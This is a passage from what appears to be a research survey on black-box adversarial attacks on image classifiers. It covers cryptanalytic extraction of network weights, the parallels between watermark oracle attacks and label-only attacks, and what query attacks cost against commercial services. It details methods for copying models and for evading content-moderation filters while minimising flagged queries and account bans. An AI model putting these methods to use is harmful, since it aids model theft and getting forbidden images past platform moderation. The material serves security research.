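Carlini and colleagues therefore borrowed from differential cryptanalysis, in which a codebreaker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference passes through the cipher. Cipher designers make sure that changing a single bit disturbs many of the nonlinear steps. A ReLU network lacks this protection. Ito, Miura and Todo point out in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that a small enough change to the input normally switches no ReLU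 on or off, so the network responds like a plain weighted sum. They consider this a key reason networks are so much easier to break than ciphers.

Copying a model is only partly like breaking a cipher. A cipher counts as broken once an attacker can distinguish its output from random data, but someone copying a model has to recover its weights. Networks also compute with rounded numbers, so the attacker has to deal with rounding errors that don't arise in a cipher's exact arithmetic.

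### Recovering one neuron

Suppose an oracle returns the output of a single neuron, max(0, 2x − y + 1). The output is 0 wherever 2x − y + 1 is negative and rises at a constant slope elsewhere. The attacker wants to find the kink where these two parts meet.

They hold y at 3 and let x vary between −4 and 5. Two queries close together give the slope at any point. The slope is 0 at x = −4 and 2 at x = 5, so there is a kink in between. At the midpoint, x = 0.5, the slope is still 0, and at x = 2.75 it is 2, so the kink lies between 0.5 and 2.75. Halving the interval further narrows it toward x = 1.

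At x = 5 the output is 8 and the slope is 2, so a straight line from there reaches 0 at x = 1. The attacker can also take a shortcut by calculating this point and confirming it with one more query.

The slopes on the active side give the weights. At (2, 3) the output is 2. Raising x by 0.01 gives 2.02, and raising y by 0.01 gives 1.99, so the weights are 2 and −1. The neuron's sum is 0 at the kink, (1, 3). There the weighted inputs add up to 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, so the constant is 1.

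In a real network, the next layer multiplies the neuron's value by another weight and adds the values of other neurons. Suppose the multiplier is 5 and the other neurons contribute slopes of 3 for x and 4 for y near the kink. The attacker then measures the following:

| | Slope for x | Slope for y |
|---|---|---|
| Active side of the kink | 13 | −1 |
| Inactive side | 3 | 4 |
| Difference | 10 | −5 |

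Subtracting removes the other neurons, because they behave the same on both sides. The result is five times the true weights, but the factor of five doesn't matter because 5 × max(0, 2x − y + 1) is the same function as max(0, 10x − 5y + 5).

But the attacker doesn't yet know which side is active. Subtracting in the other order gives −10 and 5, which describes a neuron that has the same kink but switches on in the opposite direction. To find out which is right, the attacker looks for two inputs that leave the rest of the layer unchanged, one moving this neuron's sum slightly above 0 and the other slightly below. Only the move to the active side changes the oracle's output.

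### From one neuron to a network

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output and treat the second layer as if it were the first, and so on to the last layer. While working on the first layer, they also find kinks from deeper layers. These are easy to recognise in principle, because kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights wherever the attacker finds them, while kinks from deeper neurons usually don't.

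An error of one part in a million in the first layer grew to one in ten thousand in the second, which could be enough to make the third unrecoverable. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the approximate weights to predict where a neuron's kinks should be, searched nearby for their exact positions, and recalculated the weights from those.

| Inputs, neurons in each hidden layer, outputs | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error |
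|---|---|---|---|
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

Copying the largest network, an MNIST digit classifier, took about 30 queries per parameter and less than an hour of computing. An earlier method used fewer queries on the same network, about 1.2 million, but its copy's output could be wrong by more than 30.

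The attack assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, could send any numbers as input, and received the network's raw output with 64-bit precision. If a layer had more neurons than inputs, the attacker also had to try all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for its n neurons.

### Deeper networks and unknown architectures

According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time in 2024 and reported extracting a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or 1.2 million parameters. But they assumed that the attacker had already recovered the weights up to sign, a step that in practice had stopped working after the third layer.

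Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. In deeper layers, the equations for a neuron's weights often had too little information to determine a unique solution, and kinks from later layers were mistaken for kinks in the layer under attack. After addressing both problems, they carried out the first complete extraction in polynomial time, on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copies' relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. The networks were much deeper than before, but had far fewer neurons than in the 2024 experiment.

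The attacker no longer has to know the architecture either. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, start by guessing that a layer has one neuron and raise the guess step by step. If the guess is three too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in three zeros. Shen and colleagues used such signs to copy fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives the whole output of the previous layer, but their attack still needs the network's raw output.

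### Copying the weights from labels alone

A label doesn't change gradually with the input, so it gives an attacker no slope to measure. Several researchers had therefore regarded returning only the label as a defence against exact copying, as *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) notes. That paper overcame the defence, but only for networks with up to four hidden neurons, and its method needed exponential time to find the signs of the weights.

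In their label-only attack from the same year, Carlini and colleagues looked for neurons by examining the shape of the decision boundary. The boundary is flat as long as no neuron switches on or off, and it normally bends where one does. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" when max(0, 2x − y + 1) + y − 3 is positive and "cat" otherwise. The boundary follows the line y = 3 where the neuron is inactive and the line x = 1 where it is active, because the y terms then cancel. The two lines meet at a right angle at (1, 3), a point where the neuron switches on or off.

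An attacker who follows the boundary by querying labels will notice the corner at (1, 3). One corner isn't enough, because many lines pass through it. But if the boundary between two other classes bends at (−1, −1) because of the same neuron, the line through both corners is y = 2x + 1, which gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign.

To find a neuron's sign, the attacker starts at a corner and moves along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. The distance tends to be shorter on the side where the target neuron is active, because its changing value affects the later layers. This holds only on average, so for some neurons the attacker has to take a vote over 1,000 or more corners.

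Carlini and colleagues recovered 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers, but their experiment took shortcuts. The program calculated the boundary's direction from the network's weights instead of by querying, and it assumed that all earlier layers had already been recovered perfectly. The reported 16 hours for recovering weights also left out the time to sort the corners by neuron, which would have taken weeks if done naively. The experiment tested the parts of the method, but a complete attack from queries alone had not yet been carried out.

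Ito and colleagues then questioned whether the method takes polynomial time. A neuron that is active for every input never switches, so it leaves no bends, but its value still affects every later layer. The researchers found that some neurons in the deeper layers of trained networks switch only after exponentially many queries. They recover such a neuron's effect from the bends of neurons in the next layer, so the copy behaves like the original as long as the neuron stays active.

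The same researchers carried out the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks in September 2026. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) replaced the walks with a calculation that reuses the bends already found. In a test with 50 bends per neuron, the calculation got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the walks.

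| Training data | Hidden layers of 16 neurons | Queries | Agreement with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

Nearly all the queries went into finding bends. The smaller networks have about 13,500 parameters, so copying them took roughly 390,000 queries per parameter, compared with about 30 in the largest raw-output attack of 2020. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random inputs, so their figures do not directly measure how often the copies agree with the originals on pictures of real digits.

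### Limits on exact copying

These networks are all small. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, over 1,000 times as many as the networks copied from labels alone. It is also a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights across the whole image. Researchers have begun to attack convolutional networks and activation functions other than ReLU, according to the reference list of *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026). In 2020, Carlini and colleagues considered ReLU the only assumption their attack could not drop, because a function without straight pieces has no kinks to find.

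Numerical precision may be the hardest limit to overcome. Many deployed networks compute with 16-bit numbers, which near 1 are about 0.001 apart. This rounding can hide the effect of a small change to the input, just as rounded confidence scores can. A larger change would have a visible effect, but it might switch several neurons at once and make their kinks hard to tell apart. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules out these query attacks for its own 16-bit convolutional networks and instead studies whether an attacker can recover the weights by measuring a device's power consumption.

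### When a copy repays its queries

A direct attack needs new queries for every image, but a copy of the model can be reused for any number of images. If making the copy takes C queries and a direct attack takes q queries per image, copying uses fewer queries in total when there are more than C/q images to attack, provided that adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the original model.

Papernot and colleagues produced 10,000 adversarial examples from 800 queries to Amazon's model, or about 12 examples per query. SignHunter averaged 12 queries per digit on a different MNIST network, even with access to scores, so at that rate 800 queries would have covered about 67 digits. A substitute therefore suits a spammer who has many messages to send and can accept that some will fail. A direct or hybrid attack is better for a single image that must receive a particular label, because the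 attacker can keep querying until it works.

Making an exact copy of a model in order to attack it almost never saves queries. At 12 queries per digit, the 3.0 million queries used to copy the largest network of 2020 would have been enough to attack about 250,000 digits directly. The 5.3 billion queries for a label-only copy would be enough for 5.3 million attacks of 1,000 queries each. Extracting the weights makes sense for someone who wants the model itself, or who owns the device it runs on and can query it for free.

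## Did image-recognition research inherit these methods or reinvent them?

The evidence suggests that image-recognition researchers inherited cryptography's model of the attacker, mostly through research on spam filters and malware detectors, but reinvented most of the algorithms. The main exception is exact model copying, for which Carlini and colleagues openly took methods from differential cryptanalysis. Label-only attacks on image classifiers closely resemble attacks on watermark detectors from a decade or more earlier, but image researchers may not have known that work. Both kinds of attack assume an attacker whom cryptographers had already defined.

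### An inherited attacker

Citations connect image-recognition research to earlier work on attackers who choose inputs and read the answers. Lowd and Meek cited Angluin's work on queries when they defined the spammer's problem in 2005, and Nelson and colleagues extended their results to convex classifiers. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli count both papers as pioneering work on black-box attacks. Some of the first researchers to estimate an image classifier's gradient from its scores also credited Nelson and colleagues with the first query-based attacks.

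Image-recognition research inherited a way of stating the problem through this chain. Image attacks don't use the corner search of Nelson and colleagues, which is impractical on images. The chain also leads back to learning theory more directly than to cryptography. Angluin wrote about learners, and Rivest, who worked on both subjects, matched her membership queries to chosen plaintexts.

The shared vocabulary is weaker evidence. *SurFree* points out that watermarking researchers used "oracle attack" for what image researchers now call a black-box attack. Computer-security researchers also used "oracle" in this way. *How Watermarks Fail*, a blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, recommends using a watermark detector as an oracle if the attacker cannot take it apart, as its writer recalls doing in an analysis of a music-industry scheme. The term originated outside cryptography,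 in the theory of computation, where Alan Turing introduced oracles in 1939.

Cryptography and machine learning also use the term "zero-knowledge" differently. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who knows almost nothing about the classifier. They add that the term is an exaggeration, because even this attacker knows what the classifier is for and roughly what kind of input it uses.

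### How close was watermarking to cryptography?

Ingemar Cox, who published the first sensitivity attack with Linnartz, argued with Doërr and Furon in *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography* (2006) that watermarking is a form of communication, concerned with getting a message through a noisy channel, and that most analogies with cryptography are misleading. On this view, the resemblance between image attacks and watermark attacks does not give image attacks a cryptographic origin.

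Their main example is the secret key. A codebreaker who guesses a 256-bit key must get every bit right, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A watermark's secret pattern is also a list of binary choices, but an attacker needs only a rough copy. In earlier experiments, a correlation of 0.4 with the true pattern, or 70% of the signs right, was enough to remove a watermark while keeping the image in good condition. Cox and colleagues calculated that a random guess at n signs is this accurate with a probability of about 2 to the power −0.12n, which is about 1 in 1.8 billion for 256 signs.

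A pattern with one sign for every pixel of a photograph would still be far too long to guess. The more important difference is that a codebreaker can't tell when a guess is close, because a key with one wrong bit produces unrelated text. Attackers of watermark detectors and image classifiers can improve a poor solution gradually, so their problem is one of numerical optimisation. The Blind Newton attack, for example, chooses its step length by Armijo's rule, which is standard in that field.

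Cox and colleagues also rejected the analogy with public-key encryption. Several researchers had hoped that using one key to embed the watermark and another to detect it would let people read the mark without being able to remove it. These schemes resisted oracle attacks better, but anyone who obtained the detection key could compute a nearby image without the mark.

Watermarking researchers did read cryptography. *The Return of the Sensitivity Attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2005) cited work on zero-knowledge watermark detection, which lets an owner prove that a mark is present without revealing it. Such a proof hides the secret but still gives a yes-or-no answer, which is all the sensitivity attack requires. A year later, *Zero-knowledge watermark detector robust to sensitivity attacks* (Troncoso-Pastoriza and Pérez-González, 2006) proposed a design meant to keep the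 secret hidden and also withstand sensitivity attacks. From the cryptographers' side, *From Weak to Strong Watermarking* (Hopper, Molnar and Wagner) defined watermark security in terms of computational complexity and remarked that earlier work had paid little attention to such formal goals.

Watermarking therefore shared cryptography's attacker and some of its researchers. Its query algorithms came from elsewhere.

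### Three attacks side by side

The Blind Newton attack dates from 2006, OPT from 2018 and HopSkipJump from 2019. All three look for the shortest perturbation that changes a yes-or-no answer or a label.

| | Blind Newton | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search to the boundary | Double the step until the answer changes, then halve the interval | Take equal steps until the label changes, then halve the interval | Halve the line between the original and an image with another label |
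| Quantity minimised | Squared distance to the boundary along a direction | Distance to the boundary along a direction | Distance from the original to a point on the boundary |
| Gradient estimate | Change one component of the direction at a time and measure the distance again | Change the whole direction at random, 20 times, and measure the distance again | Nudge a boundary point at random and add up the directions according to the labels |
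| Reduction of dimension | Measure some components and set the rest to zero | None: random changes cover the whole space | None at first; QEBA added it in 2020 |

OPT is the closest match to Blind Newton, since minimising a distance or its square leads to the same answer.

The main difference is the number of queries needed to estimate the gradient. For an ImageNet-sized input, Blind Newton has to measure 150,528 distances to estimate every component, which takes about 3 million queries at 20 per distance. OPT uses 20 random changes, which take a few hundred queries. But Comesaña and Pérez-González had already explained in 2007 that an attacker could use a rough gradient that leaves out most components, because a small enough step still shortens the distance as long as the estimate points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. Attacks that average over random directions work for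 the same reason.

HopSkipJump differs more from Blind Newton because it does not remeasure the distance for each test direction. In this respect it is closer to Cox and Linnartz's original sensitivity attack of 1997. That attack estimated a correlation detector's secret pattern, which is the normal to the detector's boundary. HopSkipJump also estimates the normal from the answers around a single boundary point, but it changes all the pixels at once, in random directions, instead of one at a time.

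In *SurFree*, Thibault Maho, Teddy Furon and Erwan Le Merrer go further, arguing that the watermarking literature that began in 1997 already contained all the ingredients of current label-only attacks. They list binary search for the boundary, gradient estimation at a boundary point, and dimension reduction. They call HopSkipJump "very similar" to Blind Newton. The Boundary Attack's random walk also has a precedent in the last watermarking paper they cite on the subject, which used random directions without estimating a gradient.

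This describes the parts fairly but leaves out how much the later researchers gained by combining and tuning them, since nobody had used the 2006 method to attack a deep network within a few thousand queries. Image researchers also worked out how accurate an estimate is for a given number of queries and how to divide the queries between rounds. HopSkipJump increases the number of queries per round in proportion to the square root of the round number, while GeoDA's recommended numbers form a geometric sequence. A watermark detector has only two answers, so its attackers never had to reach one particular label among a thousand.

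Similar algorithms don't show that one group copied another. Halving an interval and measuring a slope are textbook methods, and anyone who has to find a nearby boundary from yes-or-no answers is likely to try them.

### Two fields working in parallel

Quiring, Arp and Rieck, in *Forgotten Siblings*, compared watermarking with machine-learning security and concluded that the two communities had worked in parallel, developing similar attacks and defences without noticing. They matched the two fields term by term:

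| Machine learning | Watermarking |
|---|---|
| Feature space: the numbers that describe an input | Media space: pixel values or sound samples |
| Classifier | Watermark detector |
| Evasion attack: change an input so that the classifier gets it wrong | Oracle attack: change a marked image so that the detector misses the mark |
| Model extraction: copy the classifier's decision boundary | Watermark estimation: recover the secret pattern |

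The two attacks in the third row solve the same minimisation problem, except that one targets a detector and the other a classifier. Quiring and colleagues therefore advised researchers to use Blind Newton directly on classifiers.

They didn't test that advice. Their own attack instead applied a machine-learning method to watermarking. They trained a small neural network on 40,000 greyscale images, half of them marked, to imitate the detector of the Broken-Arrows scheme. They then followed the network's gradient to remove the watermark, and checked the results with the real detector. This worked on all 250 test images, with an average PSNR of 39.38 dB. The attacker had to know which frequencies carried the mark and have a large collection of marked and unmarked images, but didn't need to know the details of the algorithm. Attacks designed by hand for this scheme damaged the images less.

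Defences from each field also worked in the other. A machine learning method that rejects unnatural-looking inputs stopped the Blind Newton attack on a simple watermark, and a watermarking method that counts queries near the boundary blocked an attack that copies decision trees. Of the nine defence techniques compared, six came from watermarking alone, including all three that keep a record of past queries. People defending classifiers could have started from these results and from watermarking researchers' earlier finding that random answers slow an attacker down without stopping them.

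Watermarking and image recognition differ in ways that limit how far methods from one apply to the other. A watermark designer can choose almost any decision boundary, while a classifier's boundary has to fit its training data. White-box attacks have no useful counterpart in watermarking, because an attacker who knows the secret pattern can already remove the watermark.

Quiring and colleagues credit Mauro Barni and Fernando Pérez-González, who co-invented Blind Newton, with pointing out the overlap in 2013. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017), the first version of the Quiring paper, appeared before OPT and HopSkipJump. Anyone developing a label-only attack after that could have found the watermarking papers through it, but may not have.

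### Rediscovery within machine learning

Researchers on deep networks also overlooked work much closer to their own. Biggio and Roli objected to a growing number of papers that dated the study of attacks on machine learning from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their adversarial examples at a conference. Their own chronology starts in 2004, with a paper by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues on evading spam filters, and it includes several ideas that appeared twice:

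- **Training on attacks.** Dalvi and colleagues repeatedly retrained a spam filter on simulated attacks. Biggio and Roli consider adversarial training of deep networks a similar idea.
- **Following the gradient.** In 2013, Biggio and others used gradients to evade neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers, including a classifier of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues arrived at gradient-based attacks independently.
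- **Attacking a substitute.** The same 2013 paper trained a substitute on similar data and transferred the attacks to the real target. Papernot and colleagues later used substitutes to defeat defensive distillation.
- **Taking many small steps.** The 2013 attack also moved step by step while keeping the input within set limits. Researchers on deep networks introduced their version in 2016.

The two groups that found gradient-based attacks in 2013 plausibly did so independently, since they had different aims. Biggio and his colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could evade a malware detector. Szegedy and his colleagues were studying what deep networks learn. They expected that changing an image's label would require visible changes to the object or its background, and were surprised that almost invisible changes were enough.

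Biggio and Roli had a stake in this history because several of the early results are their own, but they did ask Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Szegedy's paper, to comment on their timeline. Most of the repeated ideas concern attackers who have gradients or a substitute model, so the timeline gives little evidence of where the label-only algorithms came from.

It was written to correct the field's history, but it does not connect the field to watermarking. None of its 125 references is a watermarking paper, although Cox and Linnartz had published their attack seven years before its chronology begins.

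### People who worked in both fields

A few researchers knew both literatures. David Wagner developed the cryptographic definition of watermark security with Hopper and Molnar, and later a white-box attack with Carlini. That attack has full access to the gradient, so it did not need the watermarkers' query methods.

*SurFree* is a clearer case of inheritance, since it cites the late watermarking work on random directions as an inspiration. Furon, who co-wrote it, had earlier argued with Cox, in a joint 2006 paper, that watermarking is not cryptography, and had helped to design Broken-Arrows. Watermarking research has since borrowed from work on classifiers too. The 2026 comparison of neural watermarks with Broken-Arrows used a label-only attack developed for classifiers.

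### Do these attacks break a watermark's security?

In *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, the watermarking researchers Gesny and Giboulot (2026) object that recent papers treat watermark security and adversarial robustness as one problem. They call a watermark secure if nobody can work out the secret key, even from many marked images. Adversarial robustness concerns how small a change to an image can alter what the detector reads from it.

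Someone who recovers the key can write any message into any image, while someone who finds an adversarial example has changed the result for only one image and may have to start again for the next. Gesny and Giboulot say that "oracle attacks" and "sensitivity attacks" were simply the names for adversarial attacks before detectors used neural networks.

They also measured how much a small change in the image can change each detector's internal output. The average was 1,079 for PixelSeal, 595 for VideoSeal and 120 for TrustMark, all neural schemes, compared with 1 for Broken-Arrows. These figures help explain why an attacker can remove neural watermarks with small perturbations. They don't rank the schemes precisely, because the ease of removal also depends on how far the output must move before the detector's decision changes.

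The distinction fits Blind Newton, which produces a single altered image without trying to recover a key. It fits the 1997 sensitivity attack less well, because that attack recovers the secret pattern itself, which lets the attacker remove or forge the mark on any image that uses it. Quiring and colleagues had allowed for this by listing watermark estimation separately from oracle attacks.

If Gesny and Giboulot are right, the watermark attacks most like those on image classifiers are also the ones least like codebreaking.

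## What do query attacks cost against real services?

In the published tests that include query counts, researchers fooled commercial image classifiers with between 3 and about 300 queries per image. At the prices of the time, that many queries cost less than a dollar. An attacker on a social network also risks being suspended if the platform keeps blocking their images.

### Four tests on commercial services

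Tests on commercial services have mostly been small. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) notes that earlier label-only attacks on these services used only three to five images each, because every query costs money. The table covers that paper's own test and three others. All four targeted classifiers that the companies had trained themselves, unlike the digit classifiers that Papernot and colleagues attacked.

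| Service | What it returned | Queries per image | L-infinity perturbation, in levels out of 255 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision (2017) | Up to 10 labels with scores | Not reported | 25 | Two examples |
| Clarifai's detector of indecent images (2018) | All scores | About 200 | 16 in an example from a related model | 20 of 21 images |
| Google Cloud Vision (2022) | Usually 10 ranked labels | 2.9 on average | 12 | 91 of 100 images |
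| Unnamed detector of indecent images (2023) | A rating from 1 to 5 | 225 or 311, depending on the attack | 32 | Half of 200 images |

Google's service chose from several thousand unpublished labels, and its scores were not probabilities. In an untargeted attack, Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph of a rifle to lower the score of every label meaning roughly "gun", until the original label disappeared from the list. In a targeted attack, they produced an image that looked like skiers but was labeled "dog" with a score of 91%. They gave no query count or success rate for either attack. On their own network, the targeted method took an average of 104,342 queries with ten scores visible and half the perturbation limit.

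The group that attacked Clarifai estimated the gradient from the scores, which took about a minute per image. They also attacked the company's content moderation model, and after 197 queries its label for a photograph of a drug and a syringe changed from "drug", with a score of 1, to "safe", with a score of 0.67. Both attacks only had to get past a filter. Ilyas and colleagues report that a targeted attack on Clarifai that relied on transfer and sent no test queries worked for only 18% of its examples.

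The lowest query count comes from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), whose attack used 20 substitute models and sent Google's service only a few images. The paper counted any change in the top label as a success, which is a loose standard for a service whose labels overlap. In the skiing example, the top two labels were "dog" and "dog like mammal", and swapping them would count as a success. Ilyas and colleagues had ruled out such successes in their rifle attack.

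The newest of these tests is from 2023, so none of them shows how many queries today's services would take.

### Prices, limits and image formats

Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries in 2019, according to Guo and colleagues. At that price, 311 queries cost 47 cents and 2.9 queries cost less than half a cent. Guo and colleagues compared their attack with only one other attack on Google's service, because the rest could have needed up to 100,000 queries per image, which would have cost $150.

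Rate limits can matter more than prices. X, formerly Twitter, allowed 2,400 posts a day in 2023. At that rate, 100,000 queries would take about 42 days. If the company replaced its classifier during that time, the answers the attacker had already collected would have come from a model no longer in use.

Laboratory attacks also send images that a real service cannot accept, because they give pixel values many decimal places, while an ordinary image file has only 256 levels per colour. RayS, the label-only attack that Debenedetti and colleagues used, normally measures distances to within 0.001, but the smallest possible difference between two image files is 1/255, or about 0.004. RayS therefore misses any improvement smaller than one level. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is why the commercial detector was much harder to fool. On laboratory networks, their improved version of RayS reached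 a median perturbation of 8 levels, a quarter of the size it reached on the commercial detector.

A service may also shrink or compress images before classifying them. If it processes every image the same way, the attacker can search with that processing in place. The attack is harder if the final image is processed differently from the images used in the search. Ilyas and colleagues tested a similar requirement on their own network by searching for targeted examples that still worked after a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way. These took an average of 3.78 million queries, compared with 24,780 for ordinary ones, even though the perturbation limit was twice as large. At Google's 2019 price, 3.78 million queries would cost $5,670 per image. The average comes from only ten examples, and compression may be easier to withstand than rotation.

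### When a blocked image costs more than an accepted one

Most papers count all queries equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for classifiers that filter out forbidden material. A user who uploads a thousand holiday photographs attracts little attention, but one who uploads ten indecent images may lose the account. They call a query flagged if the classifier assigns it to a forbidden class, whatever the image really shows, and they define the cost of an attack as

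cost = c₀ × (all queries) + c_f × (flagged queries)

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_f is the extra cost of a flagged one.

A flagged query costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an accepted one, according to a rough guess based on Meta's and X's published rules. Meta, for example, restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photographs in one album.

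At least half the queries were flagged in every existing attack tested. This is hard to avoid when an attacker nudges a point on the decision boundary in random directions, because about half the directions lead back to the flagged side. But an attacker measuring the distance to the boundary can limit the number of flagged queries by choosing which side to approach from.

| Search | Most queries needed | Flagged queries |
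|---|---|---|
| Halve the interval each time | 14 | About 7 |
| Move one position at a time from the accepted side | 10,000 | 1 |
| Move 100 positions at a time, then search the last 100 one by one | About 200 | 2 |

The problem is the same as the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, where a broken egg corresponds to a flagged query. The paper's title refers to this puzzle.

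This changes which attacks are worth improving. OPT gains a lot from the slower searches because it uses 98% of its queries to measure distances. HopSkipJump uses 93% of its queries on random nudges, so it gains much less unless it estimates the gradient the way OPT does. The table shows the cost, measured in flagged queries, of reaching a median L2 distance of 10 on ResNet-50. The figures for the modified attacks are derived from the ratios that Debenedetti and colleagues report.

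| Attack | Flagged queries | All queries | Cost if c_f is 1,000 × c₀ | Cost if c_f is 10,000 × c₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 4,975 | 9,731 | 4,985 | 4,976 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 1,752 | 955 | 953 |
| OPT, modified | 686 | About 1.7 million | About 2,400 | About 850 |
| HopSkipJump, modified | About 610 | About 1.1 million | About 1,700 | About 720 |

OPT is the worst of the four by the first measure, but its modified version makes fewer flagged queries than ordinary HopSkipJump. Which of these two is cheaper depends on the price of a flagged query. At the low end of the estimated range, ordinary HopSkipJump is the cheapest attack in the table, but at the high end both modified attacks are cheaper. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that L2 attacks of this kind may not be worth their cost against a real platform.

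Under an L-infinity limit, ordinary RayS needed 328 queries to reach a median of 8 levels, and 244 of them were flagged. A version that searches in two stages and stops measuring once it finds a big enough improvement cut the flagged queries to about 138. It also made slightly fewer accepted queries, so it costs less however the two kinds of query are priced.

On the commercial detector, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The modified attack needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. If seven violations use up an account, as under Meta's rules, the attacker would need 25 accounts for the first attack and 12 for the second. If the platform also charged Google's 2019 price, the 86 extra queries would cost 13 cents and save 13 accounts, so the modified attack would be cheaper as long as an account cost more than a cent. These account totals are rough, because Meta's penalty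 at the seventh violation was only a one-day restriction.

By this measure, score-based attacks look worse than their low query counts suggest. They usually start from the original image, so the classifier flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds. On the same assumption, the 200 queries per image in the Clarifai test would use up about 29 accounts. An attacker with ready-made substitute models, at 2.9 queries per image, would incur only about two violations, because only the failed attempts are flagged. Training a new substitute on the filter's own answers would reduce this advantage, because the attacker would need labels for forbidden images as well as harmless ones.

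### Why published counts are hard to compare

Two attacks with different query counts may have started with different knowledge. Suya and colleagues therefore sorted the attacks in their survey by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, what the target returns for each query, how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has. They also noted which attackers had ready-made models.

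One of their experiments shows how much this matters. In its original evaluation, the ODS-RGF attack needed fewer queries than Square Attack, but it used four substitute models and Square Attack used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way they could, by first trying adversarial examples made on the substitutes and then running Square Attack only on the images where these failed.

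| Attack | Substitute models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after trying transfer | Four | 100% | 117 |

The average number of queries also depends on the test images. In another test, Square Attack fooled Inception v3 with its first query on about 35% of the images, and a set with more of these easy images gives a lower average. Label-only attacks also depend on how many starting images they have. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet nearly doubled with 30 starting images instead of one.

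Many papers average query counts only over successful attacks, so an average means little without the success rate and the query budget. Suppose attack A fools the classifier on 50 of 100 images, using 100 queries each, and fails on the rest. Attack B succeeds on the same 50 images equally fast, and on another 40 with 1,000 queries each. B is at least as good on every image, but its average is 500 queries and A's is 100. Cutting B's budget to 500 queries would lower its average to 100, because the 40 slower attacks would then fail.

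The mean and median number of queries can differ widely, even for a single attack. Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attack using all scores took a median of 11,550 queries, but they had reported a mean of 24,780 in 2017. Guo and colleagues prefer the median because it better describes a typical image. But someone who attacks many images also pays for queries on the difficult ones, so the mean is the better guide to the total cost.

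Suya and colleagues also want researchers to report running time alongside query counts. In one label-only test, an attack based on Bayesian optimisation (a method that does a lot of calculation to choose each query) succeeded more often than RayS when queries were limited, but RayS did better when computing time was limited. An attacker who can query a device freely would prefer RayS, while one who pays for each query might prefer the Bayesian attack.

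### Attacks as a game with fixed rules

Cryptographers often define security through a game, whose rules say exactly what the attacker may see and what counts as winning. Fenaux and Kerschbaum, in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, wrote a game of this kind for attacks on classifiers:

1. The defender trains a classifier.
2. The rules give the attacker certain sources of information. These may concern the model, the data, the training method or the defence. If the attacker can make queries, the rules also say how many are left.
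3. The attacker prepares an input and checks it with a distinguisher, a test that tries to tell adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. In most experiments, this is simply a limit on the perturbation.
4. The defender applies their own distinguisher, which may differ from the attacker's. If it rejects the input, the attacker loses. Otherwise, the attacker wins if the classifier gives a wrong label or, in a targeted game, the chosen label.

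The framework also ranks one source of information at least as high as another if the attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. Model parameters rank above scores, and scores above labels, because the attacker can compute scores from the parameters, and the label is the class with the highest score. The framework doesn't rank parameters against training data, so an attack that uses one is not directly comparable with an attack that uses the other.

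Fenaux and Kerschbaum also object to the plain success rate, which makes an attack look good if the classifier was already poor. They suggest squaring the success rate and subtracting the square of the error rate on unaltered images. For example, a group of defended ImageNet networks mislabelled 68.5% of images under one white-box attack, but had already mislabelled 39.3% of unaltered images. The attack's score is 0.685² − 0.393², or about 0.31.

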